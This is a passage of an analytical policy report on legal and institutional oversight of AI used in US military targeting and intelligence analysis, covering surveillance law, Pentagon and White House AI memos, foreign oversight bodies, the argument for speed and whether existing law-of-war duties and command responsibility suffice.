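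Different rules apply if the material concerns a US person, broadly an American citizen, permanent resident or company. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order before agencies target such a person's communications. Section 702 of the act lets the NSA target foreigners abroad without an individual order for each, and the NSA also collects messages that Americans send them. The section lapses unless Congress renews it. Executive Order 12333 of 1981 governs much of the remaining collection abroad, and it lets agencies collect, keep and share information about US persons only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. A president can amend the order, but not the act, without Congress.

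The procedures regulate collection, searches, storage and sharing. They are harder to apply to a model that processes a whole dataset and returns a summary, because nobody has searched for an American by name. Purchased data is another weak point, since the Pentagon's procedures treat information that anyone can buy as publicly available. A single location record from a phone app may reveal little, but software can combine many of them to show where someone went over a month.

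### The Pentagon's AI memo and civilian harm plan

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Hicks issued a memo on putting them into practice. Its six tenets cover governance, users' trust in the systems, building and buying them, the requirements they must meet, cooperation with allies and others, and training. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the memo applies to AI in general, including decision-support systems.

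The Pentagon's responsible AI memo has little legal force. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the subject: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". She added that it was not a department instruction, although the department had signalled that staff should implement it. A programme manager who ignores a tenet may have to explain this to a superior but has not broken a law. The memo still seems to be in effect, since the GAO measured ten projects against it in a report of 14 October 2026, nine months after Hegseth's memo calling for an "AI-first" force.

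Lloyd Austin, then US defense secretary, issued the 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. It ordered the Defense Department to set up a centre of expertise and civilian harm teams at the commands, and to work against misidentification of targets, including through confirmation bias. The plan was largely a list of tasks with deadlines. A department instruction of December 2023 turned much of it into standing policy, but neither document gives civilian harm teams a veto over strikes.

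It is unclear how much of the plan still applies. According to press reports, the Pentagon moved in 2025 to close the offices that carried it out. Congress had already written the centre of expertise into law, so Hegseth cannot lawfully abolish it by memo, though he can leave it with very few staff. The new civilian harm material in the April 2026 doctrine suggests that the Joint Staff, at least, did not drop the subject.

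### What the June 2026 memorandum replaced

The newest and most senior text is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. It binds the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It also rescinds President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 "and associated guidance".

That phrase probably includes the framework the Biden administration published with its memorandum. The framework matters more for targeting than the memorandum does. It prohibited agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing of the system and oversight by trained staff. Agencies could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. A human had to stay involved in actions critical to a president's decision to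 use nuclear weapons. For uses the framework classed as high-impact, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Trump's memorandum sets general duties instead. Agencies must test AI and make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable means that people can monitor what the system does and correct it. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable at every level. Agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance clause adds little protection, because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited and the clause does not cover lawful uses that some might consider unwise, such as building profiles from purchased data.

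Outside readers disagree about whether the memorandum loosens or tightens the rules on AI. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the memorandum removes guardrails and dismisses its references to constitutional rights as lip service. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as more cautious than the relatively free hand that Trump first gave technology companies. Compared with the 2024 framework, the rules on analysis and targeting are looser, because the public text no longer contains the specific prohibitions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts also describe the memorandum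 as revoking certain Biden-era restrictions.

Some of them could come back in a new policy on AI in national security systems. The memorandum gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to write it. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explains that the Committee on National Security Systems is an interagency body dating from 1990, and that national security systems include those used for intelligence activities, for command and control of forces and as an integral part of a weapon. Maven should therefore fall under the new policy even though Directive 3000.09 does not cover it. The policy is supposed to resemble the rules for civilian agencies, which include testing and human oversight for high-impact uses, but only "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex due on the same date could contain further limits or further permissions,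 without the public knowing which.

The memorandum also restricts suppliers, making their terms of use a much weaker check on the government. Contracts or other arrangements must ensure that, without the government's knowledge and approval, no company can block, degrade or materially alter an AI system that the forces depend on. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the main policies to become contract terms (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The memorandum followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, the Associated Press reported.

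Trump can amend the memorandum at any time, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A person harmed because an agency skipped the required testing would need another law to sue under.

### Who may look, and who can stop a strike

Commanders and their civilian superiors have the power to halt a particular strike. Other overseers advise, investigate, control money or, in the case of the surveillance court, rule on how agencies collect data.

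| Overseer | May see | Must hear about | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Target folder and the intelligence behind it | Possible violations of the law of war | Any strike under that command |
| Military lawyer | The same, as adviser | Possible violations, through the chain of command | Nothing directly |
| Compliance and civil liberties offices | Their own agency's records | Breaches of surveillance and privacy rules | Little directly |
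| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records and staff | Whistleblowers' urgent concerns | Nothing directly |
| Intelligence committees | Intelligence activities and budgets | Significant planned activities and failures | Funding, through legislation |
| Armed services committees | Military programmes, budgets and operations | Certain operations; changes to Directive 3000.09 | Funding, through legislation |
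| GAO | Most Pentagon records; much less on intelligence | Nothing automatically | Nothing |
| Privacy board | Counterterrorism records | Nothing automatically | Nothing |
| Courts | Evidence in a case; surveillance applications | Breaches of surveillance orders | Some surveillance; strikes almost never |

**Commanders and lawyers.** Federal law forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with a military lawyer's independent advice, but a commander may reject the advice and accept the legal risk. Anyone who receives a manifestly unlawful order must refuse it. Pentagon policy requires credible information about a possible violation to be reported up the chain of command. Just Security notes that a credible allegation is enough to trigger the duty to investigate.

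A strike on the clinic that resulted from an old database entry would very probably not be a war crime, because war crimes in most cases require intent. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would need to show that an officer had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. But according to Just Security, Article 92 applies only to uniformed personnel. A civilian analyst who left the entry uncorrected might face discipline at work, and the company that built the software would not face a court-martial.

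**Compliance offices.** The general counsel can refuse to approve a use of AI as lawful, which often delays it. Civil liberties officers at the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA have a statutory right to their agency's records and report regularly to Congress, but they only advise their agency's head and cannot overrule him. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division helps to teach staff the 2021 tenets, which do not give it a veto over programmes.

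Inspectors general can read classified files and interview staff, and the law protects them from most interference by the agency they audit. But the defense secretary can prohibit the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence, and the CIA's director has a similar power. Either official must then explain the decision to Congress.

An employee can also report an "urgent concern", such as a serious problem in an intelligence activity, to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. If it is, the agency's head normally has seven more days to send it to the intelligence committees. A DIA analyst who discovered that the database was full of old school buildings could probably use this route, but someone would still have to persuade a commander to stop using the entries in the meantime.

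**Committees of Congress.** By law, the intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant planned activities and significant failures. A targeting error that began with a wrong intelligence record could well count as a failure. The law does not require the committees to approve an activity before it starts. They can hold hearings, demand documents and refuse to authorise money, but ending a programme usually takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature.

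The armed services committees supervise the Pentagon. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 48 hours of certain lethal or capture operations, but only those outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict, so the rule will not cover most individual strikes once a war is under way. Divided responsibility can also leave a gap, because the intelligence committees follow the DIA's database and the armed services committees follow Centcom's strikes, while Maven connects the database to the strikes.

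The Government Accountability Office (GAO) usually conducts reviews because Congress requests them or a law requires them. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), one such review, compared how agencies, including the Pentagon, buy AI and recommended that they collect and apply the lessons. For the October review of responsible AI, the GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ, its two recommendations concerned staffing and the duties and meetings of the office in charge. The Pentagon must respond to such recommendations but does not have to follow them. The intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO inquiries into their sources, methods and operations, and their own directive on cooperation lets them withhold much of this information.

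Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to examine counterterrorism programmes. The board may read classified records and ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena, but it can only give advice. Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum. Even a full board would have limited reach, because its remit covers software that searches Americans' messages for terrorists but not a strike on an enemy navy.

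The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the rules for Section 702 collection each year, and the government must report breaches to it. The court can order changes and refuse to approve the rules, which makes it the strongest outside check on any part of AI-assisted analysis. However, it oversees only how agencies collect and handle the data, not whether the analysis was sound or whether the Pentagon should have bombed a target identified through it.

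Ordinary courts avoid reviewing decisions to strike. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, claiming that it was connected to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied this and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, El-Shifa, because judging the decision to strike was a political question for the president and Congress. The owners of a wrongly identified warehouse in Iran would probably lose for the same reason. Plaintiffs in surveillance cases often fail earlier, either because they cannot prove that an agency read their messages or because the government invokes state secrets.

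### Dutch and Canadian inspectors

In the Netherlands, a commission called the TIB reviews a minister's permission for intrusive methods such as hacking or interception before the intelligence services may use them. The permission lapses if the TIB finds it unlawful. A separate committee, the CTIVD, inspects the services during and after their operations. Its staff have direct access to the services' computer systems, including those of military intelligence, so they can look for records without relying on the services to choose what to show them.

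For a long time, the CTIVD could only recommend changes after its own investigations, although its complaints department could order a service to stop an investigation or destroy data. A temporary 2024 law relaxed some of the requirements for prior approval by the TIB for operations against countries with offensive cyber programmes, and in return allowed the CTIVD to halt these operations while they are running. The services can appeal to the Netherlands' highest administrative court. Dutch law also forbids the services from taking measures against a person based solely on automated data analysis, a limit with no direct equivalent in Trump's memorandum.

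Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has a broader remit but weaker powers. It can review national security and intelligence work in any federal department, including defence, and has a right to almost all information except cabinet confidences. In principle, its staff could trace a report from the agency that intercepted a call to the military staff who used it, whereas in the United States oversight would pass from one set of committees to another. The review agency has had more difficulty getting direct access to computer systems, and has complained publicly about its access at Canada's signals intelligence service. Its recommendations are not binding. A separate Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, can refuse certain ministerial authorisations before they take effect.

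The Dutch and Canadian bodies are useful examples mainly for the steps before strike approval, where an inspector with access to the database could ask how many entries nobody has reviewed in years. These bodies do not approve air strikes, and their countries run far smaller operations than the United States does.

### Britain's rules on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, November 2024) has a wider scope than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It covers AI across the ministry, from office tools to weapons, so a program like Maven would fall under it. Each main defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and update the assessment as the system changes, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. These instructions are mandatory within the ministry,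 which makes them firmer than the Pentagon's 2021 memo, but the ministry both issues and enforces them. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner can inspect how the intelligence services intercept communications, but has no general power to inspect how the armed forces choose their targets.

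## The case for putting speed first

Testing a tool, developing a target and consulting a lawyer all take time, and the people who now run the American agencies believe the delay has itself become dangerous. Rudd argued for speed before senators in January 2026, as the nominee to lead the NSA, and Ratcliffe did so to technology companies in June. Hegseth issued orders based on the same argument. None of them gives the full argument, but together their statements make a better case than the slogans suggest.

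### The risk Hegseth accepts

Hegseth's orders are in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo that the Department of War (2026) sent to its senior leaders on 9 January. He calls for an "AI-first" force, describes military AI as a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research means that a system does what people intend. A tool for ranking targets would be imperfectly aligned if it favoured sites that are easy to hit over sites that matter to the commander's objective. Hegseth accepts that some tools will go into use with faults like this because he expects waiting to do more harm, but he gives no estimate of either risk.

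The Pentagon's AI office must get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. Anyone who refuses the office data has seven days to justify the refusal. Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers" to a list that includes data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification", and ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Given the word "other", he seems to count some of the testing rules themselves as obstacles, not just whatever slows testing down. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute, which apparently includes much of the Pentagon's own policy, such as the 2021 memo on responsible AI.

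Hegseth presented the strategy in a speech at Starbase, Texas, on 12 January (DefenseScoop, *‘Accelerate like hell’*, 2026). According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that the Pentagon now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He has a serious point. Somebody will probably investigate if a faulty tool kills people, but nobody opens an inquiry into the delay if a patrol is ambushed while a tool that could have warned it is waiting for certification. Officials who can be blamed only for the faulty tool therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

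Hegseth's remedy creates the opposite incentive. The AI office must rank projects by speed and impact and report on them every month. It must also measure how quickly tools are deployed, how much people use them and what they add to missions. The public text of the memo does not require the office to count errors.

### Late intelligence and unread intelligence

The location of a missile launcher is of little use once the launcher has driven off. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, gave a similar example from Venezuela. He said the window for capturing President Nicolás Maduro was "measured in mere minutes" and that US special forces seized him less than four minutes after landing. He credited the CIA with the intelligence that made this possible.

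Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, gives a more detailed example from Iraq. According to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026), intercepted intelligence was taking 16 hours to reach the people who needed it to locate targets. Operational staff and engineers redesigned the process together and cut the delay to about a minute. The figures are Alexander's own, from a talk at a software company's conference, and he did not attribute the improvement to AI. The example still supports faster delivery, because intercepts can arrive sooner without getting less scrutiny.

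This part of the case is weaker for buildings. A warehouse will still be there next week, although the missiles in it may be gone. Delaying a strike by a day to find out who uses the building next door will often do little to reduce its military value.

The agencies also collect more than their staff can read. David Imbordino, who took over the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate in June 2026, said that "volume has always been a problem" and that AI could get analysts to the "nuggets" faster, according to ExecutiveBiz. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster". Bill Adkins, the second-in-command at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, sees the same problem growing with every new satellite.

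For the agencies, the most persuasive argument for AI may be that it can triage intercepts nobody would otherwise read. Even a mediocre program may be an improvement on leaving them unread, although critics tend to compare the software with a careful analyst. Target development is different because trained people were already doing the work, and Maven partly replaces their attention.

### An enemy who decides faster

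Rudd's best-known sentence, "the first priority is speed", was about cyberattacks rather than target lists. At Rudd's confirmation hearing, Sen. James Lankford had asked how he would prepare the president's options after a cyberattack, and within what limits (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2026). Rudd named speed, scale, innovation and integration as his priorities but did not address the limits. He evidently meant the priority on speed to apply more widely, though, since Matishak's sources say the purpose of his reorganisation is to deliver faster to battlefields.

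Later in the same hearing, Sen. Mike Rounds asked whether an adversary would stop integrating AI if the United States took its time. Rudd said it would not. He agreed that speed can decide who lives in combat, and said it also matters before a war, when a country can "outthink and outmaneuver the enemy". The idea is that a commander who acts first forces the other side to respond to a situation that has already changed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, goes further in a press release quoted by ExecutiveGov, saying that speed "defines victory in the AI era".

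Rounds had already announced that he would support Rudd, and his questions were leading. The exchange is good evidence of what the two men believe, but it does little to show that they are right. Hegseth's memo adds little support, since its public text names no rival country and does not estimate how fast any rival is moving. The argument also sets no point at which American staff would be working fast enough, because an enemy might always be faster, and it leaves out the risk of escalation if both sides hurry.

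The race argument is more convincing for buying software. Ratcliffe said that the CIA used to need up to 24 months on average to acquire a new technology for the whole agency, and then at least nine more for a security assessment. By then, the technology was out of date. That is surely true of language models, and an agency still using one from three years ago would face errors that newer models no longer make. But a security assessment is also a check, and Ratcliffe said the CIA was cutting "cumbersome red tape" without saying which parts of the assessment it had shortened.

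### Whose lives speed can save

Rudd's concern about delay comes from more than 25 years in special operations. He told Rounds that he knew what it meant to command forces in harm's way and to make quick decisions to protect them. He also said that timely foreign intelligence from the NSA had saved soldiers' lives. He gave no examples, which is understandable in a public hearing, so the claim rests on his experience.

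Ratcliffe's main example is the rescue of an American airman in Iran. An F-15E fighter went down on Good Friday 2026, and the CIA searched for a missing crew member. FedScoop calls him the pilot, but California Insider's *CIA Used Top-Secret Tech to Locate Downed US Aviator in Iran* identifies him as the weapons system officer, who flies in the second seat. Ratcliffe says the CIA found him and confirmed on Saturday morning that he was alive, while Iranian forces were still looking for him.

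Ratcliffe told the technology companies that this was "a technology-enabled search that only CIA could pull off", but he did not attribute the find to AI in the June speech. In April he had credited "human assets" as well as "exquisite technologies", and he would not describe the methods in detail. Outsiders can reasonably accept that the search was fast and saved a man's life, but only the CIA can say how much of this was due to AI, or to technology at all.

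Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that AI tools had let forces in the Iran war "make better decisions, faster", according to Fudan University, which cites Breaking Defense. The count of 13,000 targets in 38 days supports the claim about speed, but the Pentagon would have to publish how many of the decisions were wrong to support the claim that they were better.

Neither Hegseth's memo nor Ratcliffe's speech mentions civilian casualties, although protecting civilians may be one of the best arguments for speed. Suppose that the clinic in the hypothetical port town opened six weeks ago. The 2015 rules allow a staff to use images up to 90 days old, so everyone could follow the procedure and still approve a strike on the clinic because it looks like a guardhouse. If a program had detected patients arriving and reported this the same day, the commander would have known. Slow intelligence can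 kill civilians as well as soldiers, and spending an extra day reviewing an old photograph would not reveal that the building had become a clinic.

### One unit, one chief

Speed is another reason to concentrate AI in dedicated units, besides the shortage of specialists that the DIA's hub is meant to ease. Grumaz (2026), a retired Romanian general, makes this argument in *NSA se reinventează pentru războiul digital*, writing that the NSA's new centres are meant to put the people, technical resources and power to decide for each mission in one structure, whereas separate departments used to work on the same problem. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it fits Rudd's statement to senators that leading both the NSA and Cyber Command gives "unity of command" and allows rapid decisions.

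Hegseth wants "single accountable leaders" for the Pentagon's seven priority AI projects. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, experts thought his January memos could bring some structure to an "alphabet soup" of innovation offices. In March 2026 his deputy, Steve Feinberg, decided to make Maven a program of record, a status that gives it stable funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command was already using it. With one shared system, an engineer can fix a fault once for everyone, but everyone has the fault until somebody notices it.

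A single chief could also help oversight. If a tool fails, Congress or an inspector general knows whom to question, whereas if six offices share responsibility, there may be nobody to hold accountable. This only works if the chief is held accountable for mistakes as well as delays.

The leaders do not want to centralise everything. One heading in Hegseth's memo is "Competition > Centralized Planning", and he expects small teams to compete to produce the best tools. Ratcliffe says that the CIA is delegating purchasing decisions "to the lowest possible level". A central AI office is compatible with this approach if it supplies what everybody needs, such as data, computing power and approved models, and leaves the applications to the teams. But much of the software that analysts and targeteers use will then come from teams that the AI chief does not directly run, which will make it less clear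 who is accountable for it.

### What happens to the checks

The main objection is that speed removes the steps that catch errors. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, raised it in a letter to Hegseth after Trump ordered a quick update of Directive 3000.09. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement. He was writing about autonomous weapons and the risks to American and allied forces, but the concern applies at least as much to target lists.

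A process that produces more targets has to be more accurate just to keep the number of mistakes from rising. If one record in a hundred is wrong, a staff that prepares 50 targets a year will make a mistake about once every two years. At 340 targets a day, the same error rate produces three or four mistakes every day.

Supporters of speed can answer that software can provide this accuracy. No staff has time to compare every database entry with last month's imagery, but a program could do it overnight and flag the entries that look wrong. The function that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike is a step in this direction. Alexander, who favours faster development, is more doubtful. He expects engineers to eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, but thinks bad source data will always be a problem. He thinks the best way to detect it is "trained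 people", who have to be able to stop and check.

The leaders also say that people still decide. Ratcliffe told the technology companies that "only people can decide which path to follow". When Sen. Mark Warner asked about AI tools that hallucinate, Rudd promised never to give up the guardrail of "the human on the loop or in the loop". A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches the system and can intervene. At several hundred targets a day, somebody who is only watching may not intervene in time. A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026) set Ratcliffe's assurance beside the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, under which people would be on the loop.

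Ratcliffe also answers that the CIA will "experiment, and course correct". This is sensible for a chatbot that summarises reports, because an analyst can throw away a bad summary and the developers can fix the tool, but a commander cannot undo a strike on a clinic. Alexander makes the safer suggestion that the forces test new tools in realistic conditions, for instance at the Army's National Training Center, before they expand their use.

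Much of the case for speed still holds despite the objection if the agencies deliver intelligence and buy software quickly, then spend some of the time they save on checking. Rudd made a similar point when he told senators that "a deep understanding" is critical to speed. But Hegseth's memo does not require anyone to use the saved time this way. A staff that saved three hours on a target list and spent one of them checking the building with its own gate would look slower on his measures than a staff that skipped the check.

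## The case that existing law and command responsibility are enough

Although Hegseth's memo does not require it, the law of war arguably obliges a staff to use the time AI saves for checking, because the duty of precaution extends to any check that software has made feasible. Some officers and legal scholars conclude from this that AI has changed the tools but not the legal duties, and that the armed forces need training, testing, staff and enforcement more than new law.

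Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard and a law student, argues that existing law and command responsibility are enough in *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war. She considers how Maven and two other systems help the Army fire back at enemy artillery, and concludes that they "do not change what the law demands". Few writers hold the whole position as firmly as she does, and several of the best arguments for it come from harsh critics of how the Pentagon applies the law.

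### The attack, whatever the software

A strike on the clinic in the hypothetical port town does the same harm whether an analyst or a language model proposed the target, and the same rules apply. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, call the law "technology-agnostic" for this reason. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed by 159 votes to two, with five abstentions, that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. Antonio Coco, a law lecturer at Essex, describes the same consensus among states in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), but he warns that neutral rules alone do not settle how to use machines that behave unpredictably.

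Scholars first developed this argument for autonomous weapons. In 2012 Michael Schmitt, an American law-of-war scholar, published a reply to critics of such weapons, and in *Autonomous Weapons* (2020), Trumbull argued that existing law could regulate them. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), Wood says that critics misunderstand the duty of distinction and should look for "actual problems rather than chasing phantom concerns". The argument ought to be easier to make for Maven, because a person still approves each target.

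Rules written for a specific technology also become outdated quickly. Directive 3000.09 appears not to cover Maven because the Pentagon wrote it for autonomous weapons. A rule written for Maven in 2017, when it only searched drone footage, would probably not cover today's version either, while the duty to verify a target covers both.

But broad wording also leaves some requirements unclear. Sari and Evans point out that states deliberately left many rules vague to suit the confusion of war, and have never settled some of their disagreements about what the rules require. The main AI policy of Britain's defence ministry has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. Sari and Evans want the ministry to provide much more guidance under existing law, by working out its own legal position and telling software companies what it expects.

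In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) writes that the US military "already has the tools it needs" to use AI responsibly but lacks the commitment. She cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, so the problem is older than language models. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and Crootof says Hegseth eliminated their positions.

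She acknowledges that AI makes a difference. Bad data leads to bad results, she writes, and AI produces them at unprecedented speed and scale. So restoring the old staff might not be enough for a command that now strikes hundreds of targets a day.

### What a commander must know

Sari and Evans work through a case from a set of ethics playing cards that a British government laboratory helped to develop. A commander follows an AI system's recommendation and orders an urgent strike. The system's data or analysis on civilian movements is flawed, and the strike kills far more civilians than it should have. Whether the commander broke the law depends on what they did before ordering the strike.

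Commanders must use the information they have and any more they could reasonably obtain, check whether it is reliable, and be as certain as the circumstances allow. Sari and Evans expect more certainty from a headquarters that chooses the time and place of a strike than from a patrol returning fire in an ambush. A planned attack on the port-town warehouses would have to meet the higher standard.

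A commander can lawfully use the recommendation in two ways. If the system can verify targets to the legal standard, the commander may rely on it, as long as this is reasonable and the commander also considers other available information. Commanders do not have to test the software personally and may trust the work of engineers and evaluators. If the system can't meet that standard, or the commander doesn't understand well enough how it reached its answer, the staff must review the output themselves, which may mean reassessing all the intelligence by hand. Sari and Evans admit that this slows targeting to human speed and calls into question the point of using the system.

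A commander who does neither is, in their words, doing "no better than flipping a coin". The attack might then also be legally indiscriminate, meaning the attacker did not or could not direct it at a specific military objective.

Relying on the machine is difficult, partly because nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. Software may be able to count the people near the clinic, but Sari and Evans do not think that weighing their lives against the missiles can be reduced to a formula. The commander could use the software's count, after making sure it was reliable enough, and do the weighing personally.

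Ezekannagha reaches a similar conclusion from the American duty to assess information in good faith. Commanders have to become familiar with how their systems work, and she asks whether failing to use an available tool could also breach the duty. She argues that if operators cannot change or override a proposed fire command, the system is in effect making the legal decision even though a human formally authorises it.

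### Mistakes, crimes and reparations

Suppose a missile hits the clinic. If the commander and staff did everything feasible and reasonably believed the building was a guardhouse, they met their duty of precaution, however many patients died. If they skipped a feasible check, they probably violated the law of war, but not every violation is a crime. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) gives the example of the Third Geneva Convention, which requires captors to let prisoners of war have musical instruments. Taking away a prisoner's guitar breaks the convention, but no law seems to make it a war crime.

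Recklessness, consciously taking an unjustified risk, lies between carelessness and intent. Courts differ on whether it is enough for a war crime. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites the 2003 Galić judgment, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately, and Just Security reads the statute of the International Criminal Court as requiring intent and knowledge. Courts might therefore reach different verdicts on an officer who approved the strike knowing that the only image of the clinic was years old.

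Existing law can be strict. In April 2026, more than 100 US-based experts said the Minab school strike probably violated the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. One of them was Schmitt, who had defended existing law in 2012.

The researcher Marta Bo argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that gross failures to verify a target can help to prove intent or recklessness. She adds that because planners choose which datasets a targeting platform uses, letting it use outdated maps would itself breach the duty of precaution.

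Rona also sees a route to prosecution in the US War Crimes Act, which incorporates parts of the Hague rules of 1907. One of those rules requires attackers to take all necessary steps to spare certain buildings as far as possible. It does not list schools, so he has to argue that a school is devoted to religion, art, science or charity. The clinic would be an easier case, because the rule names hospitals and places where the sick are collected. Rona expects no prosecution under the current administration, but he thinks a later one could still bring charges, because the act has no time limit for war crimes that cause death.

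Military officers often use "command responsibility" to mean that commanders answer for everything their command does, but in criminal law it makes commanders liable only if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, military commanders can be liable for crimes they should have known about, even if they did not. Just Security describes a stricter test, conscious disregard of clear information, but the statute applies that test to civilian superiors. Both tests require that a subordinate committed a crime. If the analyst and the targeteer made honest mistakes, the commander answers only for the decision to approve the strike.

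If a state's forces break the law, the state is responsible, whoever in the chain made the error and even if no guilty individual is found. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) applies this rule even to autonomous weapons, through the commander who authorises their use. According to Kumar, the state must then make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and prosecute any war crimes.

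The American record of enforcing existing law is poor. Kumar writes that the Pentagon has made ex gratia payments, which admit no wrongdoing, and has disciplined personnel in only a few cases. After a US strike killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, the military disciplined 16 service members but found no war crime, as *Mistakes in War* (2024) recounts. Anyone who says existing law is enough has to explain why enforcement would improve. The best answer may be that the same officials would enforce a new law on AI, at least if it left investigations and prosecutions with the Pentagon.

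Even perfect enforcement of existing law could leave some civilians uncompensated. A reasonable mistake is not a wrongful act, so the state owes the victims' families nothing. After an unlawful strike, Crootof adds, individual civilians still have no guarantee of compensation. She wants new mechanisms to pay them, so on this point she disagrees that existing law is enough. But her proposal covers accidents in war generally and is not an argument for a special law on AI.

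### When nobody can examine the system

The main objection is that responsibility is diluted as more people rely on the same system. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, ask whether programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders or their superiors should answer for a crime, and think existing frameworks are hard to apply to such cases. In the clinic example, an analyst might have left an old entry in the database. An engineer decided how much that entry would count in the ranking, a procurement officer accepted a test report, and a targeteer accepted the recommendation. The lawyer and the commander then worked from the folder. Each of them may have acted reasonably in relying on the others.

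Sari and Evans allow commanders to rely on other people's testing. If commanders couldn't do so, hardly any of them could use complex equipment. Rona worries that people who do not expect to answer for a mistake have less incentive to prevent it.

Large staffs had this problem before AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. But an investigator can ask an analyst why he identified a building as a guardhouse, whereas there may be no usable explanation for a model's output. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the military itself has difficulty inspecting proprietary targeting algorithms for biases that lead it to mistake civilians for targets.

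Supporters of existing law can reply that commanders should approve a strike only after documented checks. Ezekannagha proposes a named person responsible for the system at each level, a schedule for verifying its input data, and fixed approval levels for changes to no-strike lists. According to *JUSTICE*, an Israeli legal journal, Israeli army commanders must consider the sensor data, image dates and intercepts behind a possible target. Bo points to decision logs that investigators could read afterwards.

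Together, these proposals could mean that nobody may approve the warehouse strike until a named officer has compared every building in the compound with a recent image and signed the record. If the officer never looked, the signature would be missing or false, and a prosecutor would have a named person to charge with dereliction.

The officer does not need to understand the model to check its label. An image of patients queuing at the gate is good evidence against "guardhouse", whatever led the model to that label. The check helps less when no image can confirm the model's inference, for example when it infers from a man's phone contacts that he belongs to an armed group. A signature can also become a formality when there are hundreds of targets a day.

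The checks also might not last. Ezekannagha would put her checks into units' standard procedures, which Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive. The duty of precaution would still apply after a waiver, but the signed record that makes it possible to prove a breach might no longer be kept.

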